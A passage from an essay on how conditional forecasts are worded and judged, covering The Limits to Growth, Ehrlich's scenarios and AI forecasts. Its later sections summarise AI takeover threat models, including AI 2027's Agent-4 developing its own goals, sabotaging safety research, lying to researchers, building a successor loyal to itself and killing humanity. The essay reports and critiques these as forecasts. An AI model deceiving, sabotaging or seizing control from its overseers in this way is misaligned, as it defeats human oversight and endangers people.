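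Most of the book's other hedges concern its graphs, which trace the output of the World3 model from 1900 to 2100. The best known, the *standard run*, assumes no great change in human values or in how population and industry had worked over the previous century. Industry grows until extracting the remaining resources takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output collapses, and farming and medicine decline with it because by then they depend on industry for fertilizer and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as more people die from lack of food and health care.

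Meadows and colleagues wrote that their World3 graphs were "not exact predictions" of any quantity in any particular year. They compared the graphs to what someone can predict about a ball thrown straight up. It will certainly slow down, stop and fall, but calculating how high it will go, or exactly where and when it will land, requires precise information about the throw and the wind. They wanted World3 to show only the general pattern, so they left the vertical scales off the graphs and made the time scale "somewhat vague". After presenting the standard run, they wrote that "the exact timing of these events is not meaningful".

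As a result, even people who know the book well disagree about when the standard run collapses. In *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now* (2012), the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg put the collapse just after 2010. *Foreign Affairs*, which had published his attack on the book, printed several replies under the title *Is Growth Good?* (2012). In one of them, Dennis Meadows, who had directed the project, quoted a later comparison with real data that put the collapse midway through this century.

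*The Limits to Growth* called the exact timing of events in its model "not meaningful", but on the same page it set a deadline. It said "with some confidence" that, without a major change in the present system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". "Some confidence" is much weaker than "certainly". The team explained that it had used the most optimistic estimate wherever it was in doubt, and had ignored wars and epidemics, so the model probably let growth continue for too long. If so, any error in the timing would mean that growth stops sooner.

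| What they expected | Condition | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world reaches the limits to growth | present growth trends continue unchanged | within 100 years | "will be reached" |
| Population and industry fall suddenly | the same | none of its own | "most probable result" |
| Population and industry stop growing | no major change in the present system | within a century | "certainly" |
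| The growth phase ends | none | within 100 years | "we suspect" |
| Population is still growing | none | until 2000 | "no possibility" of leveling off |
| Population reaches about 7 billion | no sharp rise in mortality | about 2000 | "we can look forward to" |

The prediction that growth will end within a century appears in three of these rows, once as a plain fact, once as a certainty and once as a suspicion. A critic and a defender can therefore both quote the book accurately and give opposite impressions of how sure its authors were.

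*The Limits to Growth* makes its broadest disclaimer after a series of model runs that ended in collapse even with better technology. "None of these computer outputs is a prediction", it says, adding that whatever validity the model has ends at the point where growth stops and collapse begins. People would change their behavior once a collapse started, and World3 could not represent that. The disclaimer covers exactly the part of the curves that frightened readers, and it is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that a sudden decline is the most probable result. The fairest reading is that the book firmly predicts an end to growth and considers a collapse likely, without claiming to have modeled it.

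Donella Meadows (2012), lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, wrote in a 1995 column that the book "makes no absolute predictions", only "if, then" statements. This is nearly right. The clearest exception is the book's claim that population could not level off before 2000, "even with the most optimistic assumption of decreasing fertility". That claim was as categorical as anything Ehrlich wrote, and it was correct, because most of the parents of 2000 had already been born.

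The forecast of 7 billion people in 2000 was less accurate. Its condition was met, since mortality did not rise sharply, but the world had only about 6.1 billion people that year and did not reach 7 billion until 2011. The predicted total was about 15 percent too high, and the predicted growth from 3.6 billion in 1970 was more than a third too high.

Jørgen Randers, another of the book's authors, told *Foreign Affairs* that the population had reached only six billion in 2000, "as forecast" in the standard run, rather than the seven billion most demographers had expected. But the text of his own book more than once gave the figure as seven billion. The six billion must come from the curve in the standard run, which was printed without a vertical scale. He and his colleagues had told readers not to treat that curve as a prediction. If that warning excuses the graphs' errors, the team shouldn't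 claim credit for their accuracy.

### Nine years of gold

The dates critics quote come from a table of nineteen fuels and minerals. For each resource, Meadows and colleagues listed the known reserves and a "static index", the number of years those reserves would last at the current rate of use. They then calculated how long the reserves would last if use kept growing.

The formula takes a few steps. Call the static index *s*, so that the reserves equal *s* times this year's use. If use grows at a rate *r*, then after *t* years it is e^(rt) times what it is now. Adding up all the use over *T* years gives (e^(rT) − 1)/r times this year's use. The reserves run out when this total equals *s*, so e^(rT) = rs + 1, and

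T = ln(rs + 1) / r.

Gold had a static index of 11 years, and the US Bureau of Mines expected demand for it to grow by 4.1 percent a year. Multiplying 0.041 by 11 gives an *rs* of 0.451. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives about 0.372, and dividing that by 0.041 gives 9 years. To allow for large new discoveries, the team repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, which raises *s* to 55 and the result to 29 years. Five times as much gold lasts only about three times as long because demand keeps growing.

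| Resource | Static index | Growth in use | Years left | Years left with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 years | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 years | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 years | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 years | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |

Lomborg counts these years from 1970 and treats the results as predictions. He says the team thought that the world could use up its gold by 1979 and would "certainly" have none left by 1999, and that twelve of the nineteen resources would be gone before 2012. He knows that the book contains disclaimers but calls the appeal to them "sophistry", arguing that the predictions were obvious from how the team presented the book and how the public understood it.

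By contrast, Ugo Bardi, a chemist who has written a book defending *The Limits to Growth*, argues in *Cassandra's curse* (2011) that none of the numbers was a prediction and that the table only illustrated what continued exponential growth would do. He blames the misreading largely on a 1989 *Forbes* article by Ronald Bailey, who wrote that the book had predicted the end of gold by 1981, of petroleum by 1992 and of copper by 1993. Bardi says other critics passed the story on until a Harvard economist repeated it in an academic journal.

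The text supports part of Bardi's defense. Right after discussing the table, Meadows and colleagues wrote that the actual availability of resources would depend on factors "much more complicated" than either index could express. They then described a more detailed model, in which a scarce metal becomes expensive, people use it more sparingly and manufacturers switch to substitutes. In that model chromium lasted 125 years instead of 95. So they did not expect use to keep growing until supplies ran out.

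But *The Limits to Growth* also presented the numbers as forecasts. It said the calculation gave "the probable lifetime of each resource", assuming consumption kept growing, and that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". Bardi also gets the table wrong. He says Bailey took his dates from the second column, but that column lists reserves in tons, barrels and ounces. Bailey's dates match 1972 plus the figures in the fifth column, which gives the years each resource would last with growing use.

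Dennis Meadows goes further than Bardi and says that the table "had no connection to our scenarios" and that the team dropped it from later editions without any effect on the results. But in 1972 the team referred readers to the table to confirm that an assumption in the standard run was optimistic. The run assumed that the world had enough of every resource to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, and in the table only coal and chromium had a static index above 250. Meadows also quotes with approval an energy adviser's statement that the book did not contain a single word about a limit to any specific resource by 2000. The book, however, gives copper 21 years and quotes a warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century.

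Lomborg's reading has faults too. He added the word "certainly" himself, and the team did not claim that five times the known reserves was the most anyone could find. For gold, he gives the depletion times for both known reserves and five times that amount, but his list of twelve resources uses only the shorter times. With five times the reserves, two of the nineteen resources, gold and mercury, would have run out before 2012. As evidence of how the public understood the book, he quotes *Time* magazine, which imagined cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and a few survivors of a plague tilling the freeway strips of Los Angeles. But *Time* wrote that all this would follow "if society continues its present dedication to growth".

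The numbers in the table were therefore conditional forecasts. They assumed that use would keep growing at the same rate and that the stock was fixed, at either one or five times the known reserves. Critics omit these assumptions when they print the numbers as plain dates, while defenders who call the numbers mere illustrations leave out the phrase "probable lifetime". The team warned readers clearly about the growth assumption, but not clearly enough about the fixed stock. Known reserves are only what mining companies have found and can extract at a profit, so the figure rises when they explore further or find a cheaper method.

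### When the condition fails

A conditional forecast is wrong if its condition holds and the event doesn't happen, as with the forecast of 7 billion people in 2000. If the condition fails, the forecast usually can't be judged right or wrong.

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues attached two conditions to their largest population figure. They wrote that in sixty years there would be four people for every one then alive, if mortality kept falling and people had no more success in lowering fertility than in the past. That would be about 14 billion people around 2030. There are 8.3 billion today, but this neither refutes nor supports the forecast, because birth rates fell in most of the world and the fertility condition was not met.

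Still, part of a forecast can often be tested after its condition has failed. According to Lomborg, known gold reserves in 1970 were 10,980 tons. Over the next forty years miners dug up 81,410 tons, and about 51,000 tons of reserves remained. Even the generous assumption of a fixed stock five times the 1970 reserves, or about 55,000 tons, was therefore far too low, however fast demand grew. The fivefold assumption was closer for copper. By 2012, the copper mined since 1970 and the remaining reserves together came to about four times the 1970 reserves.

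Mercury is a different case. The table gave it 13 years, or 41 with five times the reserves. (The formula gives 11 and 38.) These figures assumed that use would grow, but consumption has since fallen by 98 percent because manufacturers replaced mercury in batteries, thermometers and dental fillings. The predicted date of exhaustion was therefore never tested. Meadows and colleagues also cited a 500 percent rise in the price of mercury over twenty years as an early sign of scarcity, but by 2000 the price had dropped by 90 percent. Their explanation of how shortages develop doesn't fit mercury, which should have stayed expensive if people had given it up because it was running out.

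A conditional forecast is much more useful when the forecaster explains how the result changes with the condition. The Limits to Growth did this for farmland. It predicted a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if each person continued to need 0.4 hectares and population kept growing at the same rate, and added that each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about thirty years. By 2012, judging from Lomborg's figures, the world was using only about half as much cropland per person. A reader could therefore have moved the predicted shortage to about 2030 instead of dismissing the forecast. Even that date looks too early, since Lomborg reports that farmers had nearly twice as much potential cropland in reserve as they were using.

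A forecast is harder to test when nobody can tell whether its condition has held. The "present growth trends" in the main conclusion could mean the growth rates of the time. World population was growing by 2.1 percent a year, and at that rate there would now be about 11.5 billion people. On this reading, the condition failed long ago. The conclusion would also have been close to a truism, since the team remarked that virtually nobody thinks material growth can go on forever. The team also thought it unlikely that the largest countries' growth rates would stay unchanged even until 2000, so it would have based its main conclusion on a condition it hardly expected to hold.

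The phrase could also mean the present system, in which families and investors make their own choices and no government deliberately limits growth. This is closer to what the standard run assumed. Randers has pointed out that World3 calculated growth rates rather than taking them as inputs, and birth rates in the model fall as people become richer. On this reading the condition has held so far, and growth has to stop by 2072 for the forecast to be right. Even then, population might stop growing simply because people want few children, which would fit the forecast's wording even if none of the shortages behind it occurred.

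Someone defending *The Limits to Growth* can switch between these two readings of its condition, saying that no collapse has happened because growth rates changed, and that one is still coming because the underlying system did not. The remedy is to ask the forecaster beforehand what would count as the condition failing and how likely that is. Meadows and colleagues gave no probability that the world would change course.

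### Warnings that may prevent what they foretell

Sometimes a condition fails because people act on the forecast. The executive committee of the Club of Rome hoped for this. In its commentary at the end of *The Limits to Growth*, the committee wrote that the goal was to warn of possible crises so that people had a chance to make changes "to ensure that these crises do not take place".

If an unconditional prediction frightens people into preventing the event, the prediction is false, however much good it did. A conditional warning such as "If you keep driving at this speed, you will miss the bend" is not refuted when the driver brakes. A forecaster who hopes people will listen therefore has a good reason to state a condition, apart from any wish to avoid blame. Ehrlich ruled out any such condition in 1968, when he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever crash programs governments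 started.

If a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the warning may have prevented it or may have been a false alarm. Anyone who made such a prediction can claim that the warning worked, but they need evidence beyond the absence of the catastrophe.

The Ehrlichs suggested in 2009 that *The Population Bomb* had helped to lower birth rates in the United States. American women were having about 3.7 children each in the late 1950s, about 2.5 in 1968, when the book came out, and fewer than 1.8 by 1976, so well over half of the fall came before the book could have had any effect. The contraceptive pill had been on sale since 1960, more women were taking jobs, and in 1973 the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide. The book sold millions of copies and may well have persuaded some couples to have fewer children, but nobody can use the national figures to separate its effect from everything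 else happening at the time.

Better evidence could show whether the book lowered birth rates. If it did, births should have fallen faster after 1968 than the earlier trend implied, and fallen most among people who read it or heard Ehrlich on television. Birth rates should have fallen less in similar countries where few people had heard of him. Surveys from the time might show couples giving overpopulation as a reason for having a small family. A historian could also look for laws or clinics whose sponsors or founders credited the book.

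Even strong evidence of this kind would not vindicate the forecast of famine. Ehrlich expected people to starve mainly in poor countries such as India, and fewer American births did very little to feed them. To show that a warning prevented a disaster, one has to show that it changed people's behavior enough, and in the right place, to stop the disaster.

The warnings about the ozone layer come much closer to meeting this standard. In 1974 chemists described how gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone. Scientists later measured the damage over Antarctica, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the amount of the gases in the air eventually began to fall. Scientists can use the chemistry to estimate how much ozone the world would have lost without the cuts. Donella Meadows complains that the response was slow. By her count, people took fifteen years to believe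 the warnings and fifteen more to stop making the chemicals.

The year 2000 computer bug is a weaker case. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, even in countries that had made much less effort. This suggests that the most alarming forecasts were too high. It doesn't prove that the repairs were useless, since some of those countries depended less on computers and could copy repairs made elsewhere.

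Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* rarely claim that it prevented a collapse. Bardi writes that people chose to ignore its warning and lost more than thirty years, and Randers accuses the world's elites of attacking the messenger. If they are right, there has been no major change in the system, so the forecast's condition holds and the book's deadline still applies.

### AI forecasts for a world without a slowdown

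In August 2026, the AI Futures Project adopted a condition that serves a similar purpose to "if the present growth trends continue". Its forecasters admitted that they had not thought much about slowdowns before. They now think that forecasting the fastest feasible path is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

There is a good case for making a forecast conditional on governments not restricting AI. If a single date depends on both when AI will be able to do a programmer's job and whether governments will let companies build such AI, and that date turns out wrong, nobody can tell whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the politics. The group also publishes proposals for regulating AI, and it would be odd if its forecasts became wrong because a government had followed its advice.

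The drawback is that the condition makes the forecasts hard to refute if AGI comes late. AGI can't arrive before it is technically feasible, so the forecasters will have no excuse if it comes well before the dates the group considered likely. But it might well arrive after it becomes feasible, and then they can point to whatever restrictions there were. There will nearly always be some, because a company may postpone a training run for a few weeks for safety tests, or wait a year for permission to build a power plant. It is not obvious which of these delays count as technical.

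A slowdown should excuse only as much lateness as it could have caused. If a government stops large training runs for six months and AGI comes five years after the forecast date, the forecast was still wrong by about four and a half years. Readers could check this more easily if the forecasters stated in advance what they would count as a slowdown and how much delay it would cause.

Forecasters could also publish a probability for the condition. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20 percent chance with one, and puts the chance of no slowdown at 60 percent. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 50 percent plus 0.4 × 20 percent, or 38 percent. A reader who wants to know what will happen needs the 38 percent. The 50 percent is more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it describes what the government would be trying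 to prevent.

This condition is less of a problem than the one from 1972, because the group's median dates for AGI are only a few years away. People who read the forecasts today will see how they turn out and will remember fairly well what governments and companies did in the meantime.

### An outcome without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional forecast with near certainty but give no date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task.

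Engineers make a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. They can't read the system's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce an AI that behaves well in training but has goals its makers never intended. Almost any such goals would be easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, and with no people able to interfere. They conclude that a superintelligence would take what humanity needs to survive, without necessarily hating anyone, and that humanity would lose the contest.

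None of these steps depends on the year. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the outcome but not its timing, and they explain why by distinguishing easy calls from hard calls. They think it is often easy to see that the laws of physics permit a technology and that somebody will therefore build it eventually, as some people foresaw with aircraft and nuclear weapons. Predicting when is much harder, even for the people doing the work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later. Yudkowsky has often made the same point with chess, where someone playing against the best program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

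This is the thrown-ball argument again, and it is sound within limits. People sometimes know how a process will end without knowing when, and inventing a date would only make them look more precise than they are. Meadows and colleagues predicted an outcome without an exact date in 1972, long before today's AI warnings did. They attached a condition and used the word "certainly", but they also set an outer limit of a century.

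The ball and the chess program, however, are easy to predict because people have experience with them. Everyone has seen balls come down, and chess programs have beaten people in an enormous number of games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the prediction that it would kill everyone has to rest on theory. Barnett and his colleagues dispute how far observations of today's AI support that theory. The examples of flight and nuclear weapons support only part of the claim, because they show that people can foresee an invention. Predicting what the invention will do to the world is a separate problem, and forecasters who were right about population growth were badly wrong about its effects.

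A forecaster can also give odds for a period without knowing the date. Seismologists can't say when the next large earthquake will strike San Francisco, but the US Geological Survey put the chance of at least one of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region between 2014 and 2043 at 72 percent. Without similar odds, readers can't judge from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim how much to worry about the next decade. A reader who accepts the claim at 95 percent still needs a separate estimate of the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. If that estimate is 40 percent within twenty years, the reader should put the chance that somebody builds it in that time and everyone dies as a result at 38 percent.

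Yudkowsky and Soares also don't say how long after someone builds a superintelligence everyone will be dead, and this omission matters more for testing their claim than the missing construction date. If people are still alive after one year, a defender can say that the AI is waiting until it can act safely, and can say the same after ten. They could make their forecast much easier to refute by naming an interval, even without knowing when anyone will build the AI.

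Their condition could also become as elastic as "present growth trends". If an AI outperformed every human expert and did no great harm, they could reply, perhaps correctly, that it was not yet a superintelligence or that its makers had used methods unlike those of 2025. Their forecast has no date, but the reference to current techniques still ties it to the present. If superintelligence takes another forty years and researchers learn by then to read an AI's goals from its numbers, the condition will not be met and the forecast will not apply. The outcome they call easy to predict may therefore depend on timing, which they call too hard to predict.

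Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, so that the condition is never met. If the ban works, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. A ban is still worth having if the danger is real, but the case for it has to rest on evidence available before anyone builds superintelligence.

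## Scenarios that their authors say are not predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares predict an outcome but decline to date it. People who write scenarios date the events in them, sometimes to the month, but ask readers not to hold them to the dates. Ehrlich did this in 1968 and the AI Futures Project did it in 2025, and in both cases the dates became far better known than the request.

### Ehrlich's three stories

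In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich told three short stories about the years ahead. In the first, famines sweep through Asia, Africa and South America, a Chinese-backed junta takes over Mexico in 1979, and the superpowers fight a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the second, an epidemic spreads through a world already weakened by hunger. In the third, which is the hopeful one, the United States stops sending food in 1974 to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond help, and an imaginary Pope Pius XIII approves contraception and abortion. The survivors eventually bring population under control, after perhaps half a billion people have starved.

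Ehrlich told readers that these were possibilities and that "none of them will come true as stated". That disclaimer excuses invented details such as the pope and the date of the coup, but not the enormous famines beginning in the 1970s that all the stories share. He also challenged readers to write a more hopeful scenario than his third, in which half a billion people die, and joked that he would not accept one in which aliens arrive with food parcels. If his third scenario was the best future he could imagine, he was in effect predicting at least half a billion deaths. That toll is also consistent with the hundreds of millions of deaths in his prologue, which had no disclaimer.

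A year later Ehrlich used the same form in "Eco-Catastrophe!", an article for the radical magazine *Ramparts* written as a history looking back on the 1970s. In the story, pollution kills the oceans in the late summer of 1979, and government health officials expect Americans' life expectancy to fall to 42 years by 1980. (It was about 74.) In its introduction, the magazine said that Ehrlich "predicts what our world will be like in ten years" if environmental destruction continued. Ehrlich added a note after the story saying that everything in it dated before 1970 had happened, and that much of the rest projected trends that had already begun. Critics who quote the 42-year figure as his prediction rarely mention that it comes from fiction, although he had given them good reason to read the story as a forecast.

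In their 2009 reassessment, the Ehrlichs called the use of scenarios the "biggest tactical error" in *The Population Bomb*. They complained that critics cite the scenarios as failed predictions even though the book had said they were not predictions. Yet they conceded that the scenarios were "way off", especially in their timing. The timing errors would hardly matter if Ehrlich had never meant the timing seriously. Their better defense was that the scenarios raised subjects people in 1968 should have been thinking about, such as famine, plague and water shortages. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but the book could have raised the same subjects in scenarios without dates.

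### The story in *AI 2027*

In the foreword to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the forecasters call the story their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". They also write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Unlike Ehrlich, they don't deny that they are making a prediction, only that they are confident in it.

The story follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain, which builds a series of AI models named Agent-0 to Agent-5.

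| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents order burritos and add up budgets, unreliably |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50 percent faster |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo reveals that Agent-4 may be working against the company |
| December 2027 | People probably lose their last chance to keep control |
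| 2029 | American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

Most of the plot depends on a feedback loop in which OpenBrain uses each model to do AI research, so the next one arrives sooner and does the research faster. The company trains its models mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check their honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 therefore ends up with goals of its own, mainly to continue its research and gain influence. OpenBrain has the older Agent-3 test Agent-4, and Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though the undisturbed model had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. When the human safety researchers learn of this and other warning signs, they write a memo about their concerns.

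A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and readers choose between two endings. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, which fills the last three rows of the table, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of people. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals, and robots build factories that build more robots. By 2030 the AIs no longer need human help, and people are in the way of the factories.

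In the AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and researchers question isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds models that reason in plain English, so that people can read their plans. These models' successors turn out to be trustworthy, though OpenBrain has too little time to be sure.

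The forecasters wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. Lifland told AXRP that they added a second ending partly because a single one might make them look more confident than they were. They also wanted to know what success would take. They tried to write a version in which people had more than a few months to solve the technical problem, but could not make the international politics believable. Lifland concedes that humanity gets lucky in the published version.

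### How sure the forecasters were

*AI 2027* marks the points where its forecast becomes less certain. According to a box at the end of the story's 2026 section, the forecast up to then mostly extends existing trends, and later events are much harder to predict. The forecasters thought that AI might take anywhere from a fifth to five times as long as in the story to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. When the story reaches October 2027, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

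The extermination that made the scenario notorious is one of the parts the AI Futures Project had the least confidence in. The group runs a role-playing exercise that begins in April 2027 of the story, which its *About Us* page describes as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The extermination comes three years later. Lifland says that he now gives less than a 50 percent chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans, even if it had taken over, and that many of the forecasters were close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. He thinks keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources.

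Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues were also unsure about the title year. In the first footnote, they explained that the scenario depicts "something like our mode" for the arrival of AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A later footnote puts those medians between 2028 and 2035, a wider range than the one Landau-Taylor quotes. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

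A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and still expect it to arrive later, as in this invented forecast.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| After 2029, or never | 48% | |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has as much as an 18 percent chance. The median is late 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent. The median is later than the mode because the forecast is lopsided. AGI could arrive only a couple of years before 2027 but decades after it, and the small chances for those later years add up. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 72 percent chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it.

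The group published probability distributions along with the story. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, the company has this AI, called Agent-3, in March 2027. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also made estimates.

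| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch, three forecasters | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

An 80 percent interval leaves a 10 percent chance that the event comes before the interval and a 10 percent chance that it comes after. So Lifland gave at least a 10 percent chance that the superhuman coder would take more than 25 years to arrive. In the story he helped to write, it arrives in under two years, and the story does not include his estimate.

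### Why detail makes a story less likely

A scenario comes true as written only if every step in it happens. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. With twenty such steps, it is about 1 percent. *AI 2027* has far more than twenty steps, and many of them are much less than 80 percent likely.

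Detail tends to make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off. The second group gave higher odds, even though relations could be broken off without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

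The story's low probability also doesn't mean that catastrophe is unlikely. The 11 percent is the chance of one particular route. If China never steals an AI model, or if the committee votes 7–3, the story is false but catastrophe may still happen. Its probability is the total across all the routes to it, including those nobody has thought of. A scenario can't provide that total, however carefully its authors choose each step.

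Lifland knows that the details are unlikely. He told AXRP that the group tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as roughly when AGI arrives, whether it has the wrong goals and how far governments get involved, and then had to fill in the rest. For example, the forecasters had to pick a specific set of goals for Agent-4, and he recalls that they gave that set perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

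He has several reasons for writing this way despite the drawback. He describes much of the existing discussion of AI takeover as "X could happen, Y could happen", and he thinks few people had worked through what a takeover would look like. A concrete story gives critics something to disagree with and helps those who agree with it decide what to work on. A wide audience will also read a story to the end, and it feels more real than an abstract argument. This last reason should make readers a little wary, because Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were also responding to how real a story felt.

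Another of his reasons is that a story built from the most likely event at each step leaves out surprises. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely event for the next month will never include anything extraordinary, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. The uneventful story is still more likely than any other single story, because each of the others includes a surprise in a particular month. Even so, it gives a misleading picture of what to expect. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises, although adding some would have given critics more to mock.

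So "most likely" is a poor standard for a detailed story. A fairer standard is whether the story is typical of the futures its authors expect, both in how fast events move and in how many strange things happen. By that standard, events in Kokotajlo's story moved somewhat too fast to match his own beliefs, and much too fast to match Lifland's.

The forecasters offered prizes for alternative scenarios and invited readers to branch off from the original wherever they thought it first went wrong. Lifland says that some people submitted scenarios and a few wrote thoughtful criticism, but he was disappointed because he had hoped for much more work building on the original, given how many people read it.

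### A date for the end of humanity

Journalists disagreed from the start about what kind of document *AI 2027* was. The headline of The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) presents it as a prediction, but the text calls it a "detailed fictional scenario" about what could happen. A columnist in Cityview (2025), a Des Moines newspaper, wrote that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had released a forecast of "total extinction" and then quoted the passage about biological weapons. He called this the grimmest scenario in *AI 2027*, but he also used the word "predicts" for it.

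In January 2026, after the group published a new model with later dates, several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported that the predicted end of the world had been delayed. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", and the business magazine Inc wrote that an expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027". Kokotajlo had not predicted this. Inc had taken the date from a timeline forecast and applied it to human extinction. In the story, AI surpasses people in 2027, and people are still alive and mostly enjoying themselves in 2029.

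The AI Futures Project published a correction that objected to the confusion of modes with medians. It also objected that some articles implied the group had been confident of 2027, and that several had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The change in its forecasts was modest when modes were compared with modes and medians with medians. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year for AGI was by then around 2028 or 2029, and that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20 percent chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2027.

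These mistakes were easy to foresee, because the group had put a year in the title and explained it in a footnote. It moved the explanation into the foreword in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Lifland has acknowledged that the name led people to focus on the exact year more than the group had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that the year was not the forecasters' median.

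Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more readable, acknowledged the problem on the day it came out. He subtitled Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that they had kept 2027, although Kokotajlo's median was by then a year later, because it was still the mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland also mentions the work that changing it would have involved. The forecasters seem to have used the mode to justify a date they already had. The justification was accurate, since 2027 was among the years they thought most likely, but they might not have chosen the mode if they had been starting afresh.

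Alexander also suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly. This describes *AI 2027* better than the foreword's "best guess", with which it conflicts. There is a good case for publishing a fast scenario, because governments would have the least time to react if AI advanced quickly. Flood planners also prepare for worse floods than the average one, but they label their maps with the odds. A line under the title giving the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would have prevented most of the confusion, and the only drawback would have been a less dramatic story.

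### The model behind the date

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal made a more technical criticism. He accepted that 2027 was a possible year for a superhuman coder, but argued that the model published to support that date was badly built and had little evidence behind it.

The simpler of the two versions of Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast starts with the length of programming task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability. In March 2025 that was 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that it was doubling every four and a half months. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take a person about ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that length requires about 16 doublings, which at a steady rate would take until the spring of 2031.

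But Lifland put a 45 percent weight, and Jurkovic 40 percent, on the possibility that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6. Those 16 doublings would then be finished by the spring of 2028, three years sooner, before counting any further acceleration from AI doing the research.

The accelerating curve also reaches infinity in a finite time, a strange property that was at the center of titotal's complaint. The doubling times form a geometric series, and even an infinite number of them add up to only 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. On this curve, AI can complete tasks of any length by the end of 2028, regardless of the starting point. Even if AI in March 2025 had been limited to tasks that take a person one second, the curve would reach infinity in the same month.

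A formula that breaks down eventually can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and Lifland and Jurkovic had an argument for acceleration. They thought that someone who can carry out a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two days is harder. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish the 10 percent figure, which the original model treated as certain. To show how much depended on such choices, titotal drew six curves that roughly fit the same data, given a plausible story for each. They put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

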